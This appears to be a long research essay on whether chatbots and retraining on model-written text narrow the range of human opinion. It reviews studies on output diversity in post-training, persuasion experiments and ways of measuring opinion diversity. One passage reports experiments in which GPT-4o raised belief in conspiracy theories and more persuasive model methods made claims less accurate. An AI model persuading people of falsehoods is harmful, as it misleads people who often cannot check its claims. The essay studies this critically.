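Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In one experiment with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment reported collapse because it counted any rise in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the model had avoided collapse because error had stopped growing. *Context Collapse* (2026), a short review, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's improvement. That result is consistent with the bound on error under accumulation, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

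Definitions based on error can mislead about the range of opinion. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that, under replacement, a bell curve's spread shrinks to zero while its centre wanders further and further from where it started. Only the wandering makes the error grow without limit, so a bound on error mainly limits how far the average view can stray. The formula for variance does address the range, but only for a bell curve and for models that sample it fairly.

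Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect retraining to cause a catastrophic rise in error, because developers keep real data and their training sets are growing and improving in quality. They do expect some rare material to disappear, and they say that it's unclear how much and how quickly. So even prominent critics of the collapse story expect the kind of loss that matters most for minority opinions. (Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo are authors of this paper and of the two led by Gerstgrasser and Kazdan, so the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.)

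### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

If retraining does so little damage, something else has to explain why chatbots give such similar answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the stage at which variety disappears. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The study covers 13 models with 7 billion parameters, all from the same base model:

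- The three Think models come from successive stages of post-training for step-by-step reasoning. Their example answers, about 2.3 million of them, came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The three Instruct models come from the same stages with different data. Their developers started from Think after its example-answer stage and trained it on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several OpenAI models.
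- The six RL-Zero models skipped both the example answers and the preference pairs. They went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well.

The base model is the thirteenth. The researchers gave each model prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions, and collected 16 answers to every prompt. They measured how varied the words were, how much the answers differed in meaning, how far they contradicted each other, and how many effectively different answers there were. The table shows changes in variety of meaning, as percentages of the base model's level:

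| | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of variety came when it was trained on the two teachers' answers, and preference training removed only a little more. Instruct's broader examples restored some of what Think had lost, but preference training then removed much of it. Both models ended with the equivalent of about 1.8 different answers out of 16, compared with 3.4 for the base model. The data affected when variety was lost more than how much remained at the end.

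Karouzos and colleagues included prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested and value-laden topics. On these prompts, variety of meaning fell by 78% in both Think and Instruct, while the measure of word variety roughly tripled. The opening section described the same pattern, with a model giving a hundred differently worded answers that all recommend closing Mill Street at weekends.

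Still, the study doesn't show that the models lost opinions. Think's answers on PRISM contradicted each other more than they agreed, even though they had become much closer in overall meaning. The researchers couldn't tell whether Think still expressed several views or was inconsistent. They acknowledge that a model could produce varied text while leaving out whole viewpoints, or similar text that kept the important ones.

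Some of the lost variety wasn't worth keeping, because on tasks with checkable answers, part of the base model's variety came from its mistakes. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one coding test, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. Nobody can separate lost mistakes from lost good answers on the closure of Mill Street, because there is no correct answer to check against. The post-trained models also wrote better. An AI judge preferred their PRISM answers to the base model's more than 80% of the time, and the RL-Zero models that kept their variety were much less reliable at mathematics and at following instructions.

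The study also complicates the claim that models narrow without learning from other models' text, because the example answers that narrowed Think were model-written, as were many of Instruct's. But developers chose that text for training rather than collecting it by accident from forums, so a developer could remove every model-written comment from its web data and still get this narrowing.

### Drawing sameness out of a base model

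In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the sameness further back, to the base model. They first took four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families and collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between pairs of answers, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after the example-answer stage and rose to between 0.81 and 0.84 by the end of post-training.

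That left open whether the example answers had created the sameness or exposed it. To find out, the researchers fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about a thousand examples, 30 of which showed it how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope. When they asked for 100 metaphors on each of those topics, the model usually repeated one image more than any other. It most often described time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph and doubt as a shadow. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of the answers.

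Fortier and colleagues then retrained the model with one extra example for each topic. If the example used the model's favourite image, that image's average share rose to 69%. If it used an unlikely one, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it. They conclude that example answers can reveal and amplify existing sameness but can't introduce it.

Their own results show that this claim is too strong. The model learned the sandwich when they included it five to seven times. Five copies are a lot in a set of a thousand examples, but real post-training sets contain millions, and a habit shared by the models that wrote the examples could appear thousands of times.

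The more telling test involved no training. The researchers gave three base models the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and got fairly varied endings. Putting "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it made the base models behave much like chatbots. Llama 3.1 then compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

But prompting could also restore variety, even though the base model tended strongly towards clichés. When the prompt contained three well-known metaphors, Llama 3.1 described time as a river or a thief in 99% of its answers. With three less conventional metaphors, that share fell to 29%, and the remaining answers included 26 other images.

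### What the two studies disagree about

Fortier and colleagues think more varied example answers may not solve the problem, because the sameness is already in the base model. Karouzos and colleagues, by contrast, recommend collecting examples from more models and in more styles, because narrow examples caused the steepest loss of diversity. They also compare post-trained models with a base model they treat as diverse, while Fortier and colleagues show that a base model's diversity depends heavily on the prompt.

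Each study contains evidence for the other side. Think and Instruct learned from different examples but ended up with almost the same variety, as we would expect if training uncovered the same existing habits in both. But Instruct regained variety when it was trained on broader examples, so post-training data does have some influence. It's plausible that a base model can give many kinds of answer but tends to give conventional ones when it plays a helpful assistant, and that post-training makes it play that role all the time.

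The remedy depends on which study is right. If narrow examples are the main cause, developers can pay for better ones. If the cause is pretraining, they would have to change the pretraining data or the way models learn from it. Neither study is mainly about opinion, though, and a model that always compares time to a river might still describe both sides of the Mill Street dispute fairly. Fortier and colleagues also studied metaphors in depth on only five topics and tuned only one base model.

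Neither study follows models over generations. Both provide evidence that models can be narrow without being retrained on model-written text, but they don't rule out that such retraining would make them narrower.

### Why rare opinions could still be lost

Defenders of the loop hypothesis can accept the bound on error and still worry about losing rare views, because such a loss barely changes the average error. Suppose a model cuts the market-day view from its true share of 2% to 0.1% but otherwise writes good comments. If a comment has 50 tokens and the usual penalty is about 3 per token, the average total penalty rises from 150 to about 150.04, which a developer tracking it would not notice.

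Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a case of this when they trained a series of models on photographs of faces, keeping all the old pictures. Error grew only slowly, and the later models still produced both men and women, but they no longer seemed to produce glasses or other accessories.

The bounds are also averages over many possible chains of models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that this makes average error a limited guide, since developers carry out one expensive sequence of training runs and must accept its result. As in the example of the hundred towns, a view's average share can stay the same while most chains lose the view.

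The more serious problem is bias, because the proofs assume that each model's text is a fair sample of what the model has learned. In the previous section's example, a temperature of 0.8 cut a 30% minority to less than 0.1% after ten generations under replacement. Accumulation greatly slows this decline, and the minority would still hold about 21% of the pool after ten batches of model text. But its share keeps falling as the residents' posts become a smaller part of the pool. If residents wrote half of every new batch and remained split 70/30, the minority's share would level off at about 25%.

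One half of the case against the loop therefore weakens the other. If post-training narrows chatbots, and people use them to write forum posts, the text entering the pool is not a fair sample. The narrower the chatbots are, the less the proofs about accumulation apply to what they write.

Old human text doesn't cover new disputes. Forum posts from 2015 preserve a wide range of views on abortion or the death penalty, but they contain nothing about a street closure that the town proposed last month. There is therefore no purely human first batch of training text on that question.

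The base models in these studies may already have learned from AI-generated text. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* cites a survey of 900,000 English web pages newly found in April 2025, in which a detector flagged 74.2% as containing some AI-generated text. Base models from 2025 and 2026 could have learned from pages like these. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to give uniform answers, and suggest that its pretraining data may have included more chatbot-style text. Similarly, "Sure! Happy to help." may have its effect because it leads a model to imitate chatbot answers in its training data.

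The well-known metaphors had much the same effect without any chatbot phrase, and people called time a river and a thief long before chatbots existed, so human clichés probably explain part of the sameness. Repeating the tests on a base model trained only on text from before late 2022 would help separate the effect of clichés from that of chatbot text, but neither study includes such a model.

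## The case that people's opinions will hold, or that some agreement is welcome

Some critics of the narrowing argument predict that even if chatbots give narrower answers than people would, readers won't follow them. They say that people have reasons to differ and many other sources of opinion. Others argue that some convergence would be good, because people who see the same strong evidence ought to agree. The two arguments often appear together, but the first weakens the second. If people barely respond to chatbots, chatbots can't do much to lead them to the truth.

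### Opinions from elsewhere

The resident whose brother owns the hardware shop opposes closing Mill Street because of the shop. A chatbot can soften her comment, but her brother's takings will still matter to her afterward. Thejaswi and colleagues wrote equations for style that might also hold for opinions. If they did, and a chatbot had a weight of only 0.1 in what people believe, with family, work and events making up the rest, 90% of the difference between two people's opinions would remain however much they used it.

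Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Trento, argued in *Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age* (2019) that people are wary learners, choosy about whom they copy, so digital media influence them less than many commentators fear. This is a reason to expect people to give little weight to model-written discussion. *Machine Culture*, which Acerbi wrote with Brinkmann, Baumann and others, adds that machines also contribute new things to culture, from game strategies to scientific results. In one experiment, AI participants broadened human discussion.

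But a person's other sources may use chatbots too. Suppose the chatbot she uses has a direct weight of 0.1 in her opinions, friends and news have a weight of 0.5, and a fifth of what they pass on came from the same chatbot. Its total weight is then 0.2. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) treats AI's effect on cultural diversity as an open question, and notes that people may increasingly rely on AI to create, pass on and select culture.

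### Avoiding the chatbot's voice

Many readers recognise and dislike chatbot prose, which gives writers a reason to avoid it. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) reports signs that they do. It uses how predictable a text is to a language model to measure how far people's writing moved towards AI-era patterns. The measure rose by 23% in social discourse and 15% in formal writing in early 2023. By 2024 it had fallen 18% and 12% from its peaks, which would put both within about 2% of where they started. The paper attributes the reversal to stigma, especially in formal writing, where authors worried about detection. However, the themes people wrote about kept converging.

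*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) offers another explanation for a similar reversal. It covers 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, where words typical of chatbots, such as "delve" and "intricate", spiked in 2024 and then declined. If authors had been hiding their use of AI, all the well-known giveaways should have declined, but only some did. The paper concludes that newer models had probably stopped producing the words that declined. Its other measures of style and diversity showed no such reversal by 2026.

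So the decline of "delve" is weak evidence that writers are resisting. Even writers who resist the phrasing may accept the opinion it expresses.

### When originality pays

Researchers can test incentives more directly by assigning them at random. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two experiments this way with people they recruited online. In one, 200 people each wrote a short story, and in the other, 400 each wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half the participants wrote alone. The other half had to consult a chatbot, GPT-5 Mini, at least once, but could ignore its suggestions. Half of each group competed for bonuses that went only to the most original entries, while the rest could earn a bonus by meeting a quality standard.

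The chatbot's first drafts were very similar, and many of its stories began with some version of "I woke up". Most chatbot users asked for at least one complete draft, but they rarely submitted it unchanged. On measures of meaning and style, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the finished texts were. Editing restored much of the variety, but in 19 of 28 comparisons the chatbot users' finished texts were still significantly more alike than those of people who wrote alone.

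Among chatbot users who wrote camera pitches, those competing to be original produced more varied text than those rewarded for quality on six of seven measures. The same was mostly true of stories, but that difference could have been due to chance. The pitch writers competing to be original still used the chatbot but copied less from it. A median of 67% of the three-token sequences in their pitches came from its output, against 87% for those rewarded for quality. Story writers who copied little produced text about as varied as that of people who wrote without the chatbot, though they may have been more independent writers to begin with.

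*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Raghavan, provides the theory. Users of the same tool tend to get similar answers, but in a market that rewards novelty, an answer is worth less when rivals have it too. Competition therefore pushes users toward different answers.

That argument applies better to novelists and advertisers than to the people of Mill Street. Nobody there is rewarded for an unusual opinion about traffic, and a resident who wants to stay on good terms with the neighbours may do better by agreeing with them. Incentives can also favour relying heavily on the chatbot. In the simulations in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), people who let AI do most of the work tend to do better in individual competition than people who use it to support their own work, although a community does better with more of the second group.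 Jo and Raghavan also found that people with more experience of AI copied more of its text, so practice may not make users more independent.

The pressure towards similar opinions may be modest. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found an average increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the typical AI-assisted work is more similar to its peers than about 63% of unassisted works are to theirs. The meta-analysis describes the effect as small but potentially consequential because so many people use similar systems. However, it covers creative work, and people may hold their political views more firmly than their creative choices.

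### Agreement as a gain

A narrower range of opinion can be an improvement, as it was when doctors accepted that washing their hands saved lives. Two experiments from 2024 suggest that language models can help people reach useful agreement.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. People in Britain, in small groups, each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the statement with the best predicted support, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements incorporated objections from the minority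 while keeping to the majority's position.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether a model could reduce false beliefs. They asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory dropped by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims and found none of them false.

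A measure of the range of opinion could record both results as losses, which is a fair objection to treating every narrowing as damage. But later experiments show that a model can also persuade people to agree on something false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for a conspiracy theory with some participants and against it with others. GPT-4o raised belief in the theory about as effectively as it lowered it. When the researchers instructed it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

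When a chatbot changes someone's mind, the resulting agreement is welcome only if the claims in the conversation are true, and the person being persuaded often can't easily check them. The change of mind is therefore poor evidence that the person has learned something.

### What a false opinion is good for

John Stuart Mill argues in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that a society loses something even when its members agree on the truth. He was responding to people who would silence an unpopular opinion. Chatbots don't silence anyone, but most of his reasons concern what a society loses when an opinion has no defenders, whatever the cause.

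An unpopular opinion may be true, and people who are certain it isn't are assuming they can't be wrong. It may also be mostly false and still contain something the majority has missed. Perhaps the 2% of residents who want to close Mill Street only on market days are wrong about the policy, but they have noticed that the crowds come on those days. A compromise that ignored their proposal would lose that observation too.

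Mill also claims, more surprisingly, that even a completely false opinion is useful. People who never have to answer an objection forget the reasons for what they believe and hold it as a prejudice. Eventually they also lose much of the belief's meaning and merely repeat a formula. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. This counts against a chatbot that supplies conclusions to people who never argue about them, even if every conclusion is right.

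A chatbot can also state the other side's case on request, often more clearly than its supporters do. Mill would probably not have been satisfied. He thought people needed to hear arguments from those who actually believed them and would defend them in earnest. (The Habermas Machine at least began with opinions that its participants held.)

Yet Mill expected the number of settled questions to grow as humanity improved, and thought that human well-being could almost be measured by their number. Once a question was settled, he wanted teachers to find some substitute for real opponents, such as Socrates' method of cross-examining people about what they thought they knew. So Mill valued a range of opinion partly as a means of reaching the truth and understanding it, and he could accept some loss of range once people had done both.

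### How a community agrees too early

Mill doesn't say how long a minority opinion needs to survive. The philosopher Kevin Zollman addressed that question in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), using a model of scientists who choose between two methods. A simplified version has ten doctors and two treatments. Everyone knows that the old treatment cures 50% of patients. The new one cures 60%, but nobody knows that yet.

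1. Each doctor starts with an opinion of the new treatment, which the model represents as *a* imaginary cures and *b* imaginary failures. The doctor's estimate of its success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*).
2. Each doctor uses whichever treatment looks better at the moment.
3. Doctors who tried the new treatment report their results to the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. Everyone who hears of *s* cures in *n* patients adds *s* to *a* and *n* − *s* to *b*. Then the next round begins.

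Patients on the old treatment provide no information about the new one, so if every doctor wrongly gives up on the new treatment, nobody will discover the mistake.

Suppose seven of ten doctors start as if they had seen a new treatment cure two patients and fail three. They estimate its cure rate at 40%, so they stay with the old treatment. The other three start as if they had seen three cures and two failures. They estimate 60%, so each tries the new treatment on ten patients. By bad luck, only 13 of the 30 patients recover, three under the first doctor, three under the second and seven under the third.

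If all ten doctors see all the results, the three optimists' estimate drops to 16/35, or 46%, and the others' estimate is 43%. Everyone goes back to the old treatment and permanently abandons the better one, even though each doctor has reasoned sensibly from real evidence.

If the doctors are instead in a circle where each sees only the results of two neighbours, and no two optimists share a neighbour, the two unlucky optimists give up on the new treatment. The third estimates 10/15, or 67%, and carries on. This doctor's neighbours estimate 9/15, or 60%, and start using it as well. Another 30 patients will receive it in the next round, and their results may offset the early bad luck.

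With these starting opinions, the chance that all ten doctors abandon the new treatment after one round is about 10% if everyone shares results, and less than 0.5% in the circle. But the circle is slower to spread good results. If 18 of the 30 patients had recovered, full sharing would have persuaded all ten doctors immediately, while some doctors in the circle would have heard no results. Zollman found the same trade-off in his simulations, where less connected communities were more reliable but took longer to agree.

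He also found that stubbornness could have the same effect as limited communication, because scientists with strong initial opinions keep testing unpopular options. But he warned that combining the two would "make the diversity too stable" and lead to worse results than either one alone (quoted in *transient diversity*, a page of notes on the idea). His historical example was the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which researchers dropped in the mid-twentieth century after a large study failed to find the bacteria. The theory turned out to be right, although historians dispute how much that study mattered.

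The effect is also fragile. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, varied the settings of Zollman's model and found that the benefit of fewer connections often disappeared. They call cutting connections "a robustly poor recommendation". According to *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), which summarises the debate, the effect appears only on hard problems, where the better option is difficult to identify. Larger samples make it easier to identify. In the ten-doctor example, if the three optimists had each treated 100 patients instead of ten, the chance of everyone giving up after one round under full sharing would have been about one in 5,000.

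So Zollman's model is a reason to make sure somebody keeps testing the less popular option, not a reason to keep people ignorant of one another's evidence. *The Mix Matters*, which builds on the model, distinguishes norms about what to believe from norms about how to inquire. A doctor could accept that the old treatment is probably better and still give the new one to a few patients.

Too much variety can also be harmful. Hodel and West cite simulations in which scientists become less successful once they differ so much that they stop learning from one another, but doubt that any real community has reached that point. They worry more about cases such as sickle cell disease, where uniform thinking prolonged the myth that the disease affected only Black Americans, and reduced treatment options for everyone who had it.

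The doctors in Zollman's model share results and don't care about fitting in, whereas *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) studies a network of agents who prefer to act as their neighbours do. Conformity generally made accurate agreement less likely, and in some cases left the community permanently split. A chatbot that everyone consults resembles full sharing because one message reaches the whole community. But it often gives a conclusion without the results behind it, so readers have no evidence for the conclusion except that the chatbot stated it.

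### Counting independent sources

People who agree because of the evidence can give the same survey answers as people who copied their opinion. To tell them apart, we can ask where each person's opinion came from and whether each source could have been wrong independently of the others.

Suppose five neighbours each investigate whether closing Mill Street would reduce the shops' takings, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If all five say yes, and yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. If all five instead repeat the answer of the same chatbot, which is also right 70% of the time, the odds are only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, because four of the five opinions add no evidence. The feedback behind lock-in depends on this kind of double counting, in which repeated answers are treated as independent evidence.

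Scientists can make this mistake without chatbots. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that findings sometimes replicate because the studies share techniques, assumptions, data and even people, and it quotes a description of this as "illusory robustness". The ten doctors who gave up on the new treatment are an example. A survey would find ten experts in agreement, but all of them relied on the same 30 patients.

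Asking several chatbots helps less than it appears to, because their errors overlap. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites research showing that relying on the same underlying model can produce correlated errors. For numerical estimates, the average of *n* equally reliable sources is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two sources' errors. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five chatbots is therefore only as accurate as averaging about 1.7 independent ones.

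The test has to be applied to the evidence the chatbot gives. Everyone who talked to GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 conspiracy experiment heard from one model, so the number of people it persuaded is weak evidence that it was right. The documents and measurements it described are better evidence, because other people produced them and anyone can check them. Likewise, if a traffic counter and the shopkeepers' accounts both show that Mill Street's customers mostly arrive on foot, the town has two good reasons to agree, even if every resident learned of them from the same chatbot, provided the chatbot didn't make up the figures.

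## How the range of opinion is measured

Researchers measure the range of opinion in several ways. These measures can give opposite results for the same set of comments, mostly because they use different criteria for whether two opinions differ.

### Survey answers

One method borrows from pollsters. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans to nine models. For each question they read off the probability that the model gave to each answer letter, and compared this spread with the answers of the people Pew had surveyed. They named the collection OpinionQA. A model's score on a question is

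*1 − W/(N − 1)*

where *N* is the number of answers on the scale and *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is the least work it takes to turn one spread into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one step costs 0.1, and moving them by two steps costs 0.2. If everyone in a town answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" therefore scores better than one that answers "not at all".

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built an international counterpart, GlobalOpinionQA, from 2,556 questions. They compared one model with each country, using 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of

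*½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)*

Here *P* and *Q* are the two spreads, *M* is their average, and each sum runs over the possible answers. The formula ignores the order of the answers, so "strongly agree" is as far from "agree" as it is from "strongly disagree".

Both studies found that models' answers varied far less than people's. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that answer in the surveys.

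Those models are long out of date. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) scored newer ones against the World Values Survey, and GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.86. *SimBench* (2025), a broader test of how well models predict how groups of people answer, found that training models to follow instructions improves their predictions where people mostly agree and worsens them where people are divided. An average over all questions can hide the worse predictions on divisive questions, which are the ones that matter here.

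These scores measure how closely a model's spread of answers matches people's, and a model with a narrow range of answers can still score fairly well. Suppose Mill Street's residents divide evenly among five answers, from strongly against the closure to strongly in favour. A model that always gives the middle answer scores 0.7 on the OpinionQA formula. A model that splits its answers equally between "in favour" and "strongly in favour" scores 0.625, although it gives two answers instead of one.

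Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe two more failures. If a group splits 70/20/10 among three answers and a model predicts 70/30/0, only a tenth of the probability is in the wrong place, but the answer that one person in ten chose is missing. If 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group support a proposal, a model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall 50% right. They also warn that answer-letter probabilities, repeated sampled answers and percentages stated by the model are different quantities. None of them is quite the same as the answer a person gets by asking a chatbot about car-free streets.

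### Counting views

Forum comments are free text, so someone has to sort them into views. Suppose 100 comments on Mill Street split 40/25/20/10/5 among five views, and a year later another 100 split 70/25/5/0/0. The number of views falls from five to three. But a forum split 96/1/1/1/1 would also count as having five views, even though it is nearly unanimous.

Entropy takes the shares into account:

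*H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of comments that express view *i*, and views with no comments add nothing. Entropy is 1.42 in the first year and 0.75 in the second, which is hard to interpret. Ecologists, who have the same difficulty with counting species, convert it into an effective number, *e^H*. The effective number of views falls from 4.1 to 2.1, so the forum has gone from the variety of about four equally common views to that of about two. The near-unanimous forum scores 1.25.

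Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used this measure for the factual claims in models' answers because a source with twice the score is effectively twice as varied, which isn't true of entropy. A language model broke each answer into single claims, and software grouped claims that implied each other. The researchers estimated that about 14% of the time, the software left claims out of a group where they belonged. These errors make answers look more varied than they are, since a paraphrase left out of its group counts as a new claim.

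Small samples have the opposite effect. Suppose one forum has 50 equally common views and another has three. Ten comments from each will show at most ten views from the first forum but probably all three from the second. The first would then look about three times as diverse as the second, when it is actually nearly 17 times as diverse. Wright and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much of the full distribution each sample covers, based on how many claims appear only once or twice. They then cut samples back until they all cover the same share.

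Even a perfectly measured effective number does not reflect which views people hold or how much those views differ. It would still be 4.1 if the 40% view and the 5% view swapped shares, or if all five views were slightly different timetables for a partial closure.

### Distances between texts

Sorting comments is laborious, and many studies avoid it with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. If we treat each list as an arrow, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way. Pairwise similarity is the average over all pairs in a set of *K* texts:

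*S = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)*

where *vᵢ* is the arrow for text *i* and the sum counts each pair once. Some researchers report 1 − *S* instead, as a measure of diversity. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, apply it to key terms rather than whole answers, because base models often wander off the subject and the irrelevant text would pass for variety.

The average similarity between comments does not show whether a debate is split into camps. If 100 comments form two equal camps, with a similarity of 0.9 within each camp and 0.5 between them, the average is 0.70. A forum with no camps, where every pair of comments has a similarity of 0.70, has the same average. The average also changes little when rare views disappear. Suppose two of 100 comments argue for closing the street on market days and have a similarity of 0.5 to the rest, while all other pairs have a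 similarity of 0.8. Deleting both comments raises the average only from 0.79 to 0.80.

A more basic problem is that two comments about the same street are similar whichever side they take. "Close Mill Street to cars" and "Don't close Mill Street to cars" differ by one word. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) treats arguments that address the right claim but take the wrong side as the hard case for embedding-based search. Training on arguments helps, but less for new disputes. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) tested an embedding method on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, and the method's agreement with human ratings dropped by about seven points on whichever topic was left out of training. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found a similar weakness in mathematics, where cosine distance captured only coarse, surface differences in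 approach with every embedding model tested.

### Unique arguments and coverage

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, ask how often an argument is the only one of its kind. They compare every pair of arguments in a debate and count the matches, *dᵢ*, that argument *i* has within its group *G*, such as the human writers. The unique rate is

*Uₘ(G) = (1/|G|) × Σ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1)*

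where |*G*| is the number of arguments in the group and *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Each term in the sum is the chance that argument *i* has no match in a random sample of *m* arguments that includes it.

On Mill Street in the first year, a comment expressing the 40% view matches 39 others and differs from 60. In a sample of five that includes it, the chance that the other four all differ from it is 13%. For a comment expressing the 5% view, the chance is 85%. The average over all 100 comments is a unique rate of 33%, and the same calculation for the second year gives 13%. But at *m* = 100 both rates are zero, because every surviving view has at least five supporters. Kim and colleagues therefore compare groups at the same *m*, and unique rates from studies with different sample sizes aren't comparable.

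A writer could get a high unique rate by inventing positions that nobody holds. Coverage, the share of people's views that a model also expresses, helps check for this. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity, the share of the model's views that people hold. Kim and colleagues found that one model, when told to be diverse, had a higher unique rate than people but covered only 55% of their main arguments.

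In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), participants rated how well a model's answer represented their own perspective. A view counted as covered if the people who held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The researchers identified six views on gun control. An answer that reflected two of them, held by about 61% and 5% of participants, would cover a third of the views but about two-thirds of the people. A model that gives one centrist answer can seem neutral and still score badly on either measure, if few people recognise their own view in it.

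Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compared individual responses to open-ended tasks, such as thinking of new uses for a rope. They counted a response as covered if its embedding was close enough to that of a response in the other sample. A second human sample of the same size covered about 89% of the first, so that is a fairer standard for a limited sample of model responses than full coverage. Raising the models' temperature increased their coverage, but more of their answers then fell outside the range of human ones.

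### A tree of concepts

Entropy treats any two categories as equally different. In an analysis of real chats, Qiu and colleagues instead arranged the concepts in users' messages as a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups towards the root. For any two mentions of concepts, they find the smallest branch that contains both. If the tree has *T* concepts and that branch has *t*, lineage diversity is

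*D = (log T − log E[T/t]) / log T*

where *E* is the average over random pairs of mentions. Take a tree of 10,000 concepts. If every pair meets only at the root, *T/t* is 1 and so is *D*. If every pair meets in a branch of 100 concepts, *D* is 0.5, and if people mention only one concept, it is 0. "Parking fees" and "congestion charge" therefore add less diversity than "parking fees" and "baptism", whereas entropy would treat both combinations alike.

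Because the formula takes the average before the logarithm, a small share of exact repeats can lower *D* sharply. If 99% of pairs are unrelated and 1% are identical, the average of *T/t* is about 101, and *D* drops from 1 to 0.5. One concept that makes up a tenth of all mentions is enough to cause this drop, because two random mentions will both be of that concept 1% of the time.

The tree also records which topics people discuss more than which side they take. A supporter and an opponent of gun control may both count as mentioning gun control. Qiu and colleagues built the tree from embeddings, so it depends on how well those represent meaning. They used other measures too, and the results sometimes conflicted. In chats with GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, the lineage diversity of moral, political and religious concepts rose over time, while a measure based on the concepts' depth in the tree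 fell.

### When the measures disagree

Four versions of the Mill Street debate show how one measure can miss what another picks up:

| Comments or answers | Looks varied or unchanged | Looks narrow or narrower |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rewordings of "close it at weekends" | Variety of words | Effective number of views, which is 1 |
| 50 comments for closure and 50 against, all polished by one chatbot | Effective number of views, which is 2 | Similarity of style |
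| An even split over five positions, from strongly against to strongly in favour, becomes 0/25/50/25/0 | Average position | Effective number of views, which falls from 5 to 2.8 |
| Five chatbots that each give the same five views equally often | Effective number within each chatbot, which is 5 | Similarity between chatbots |

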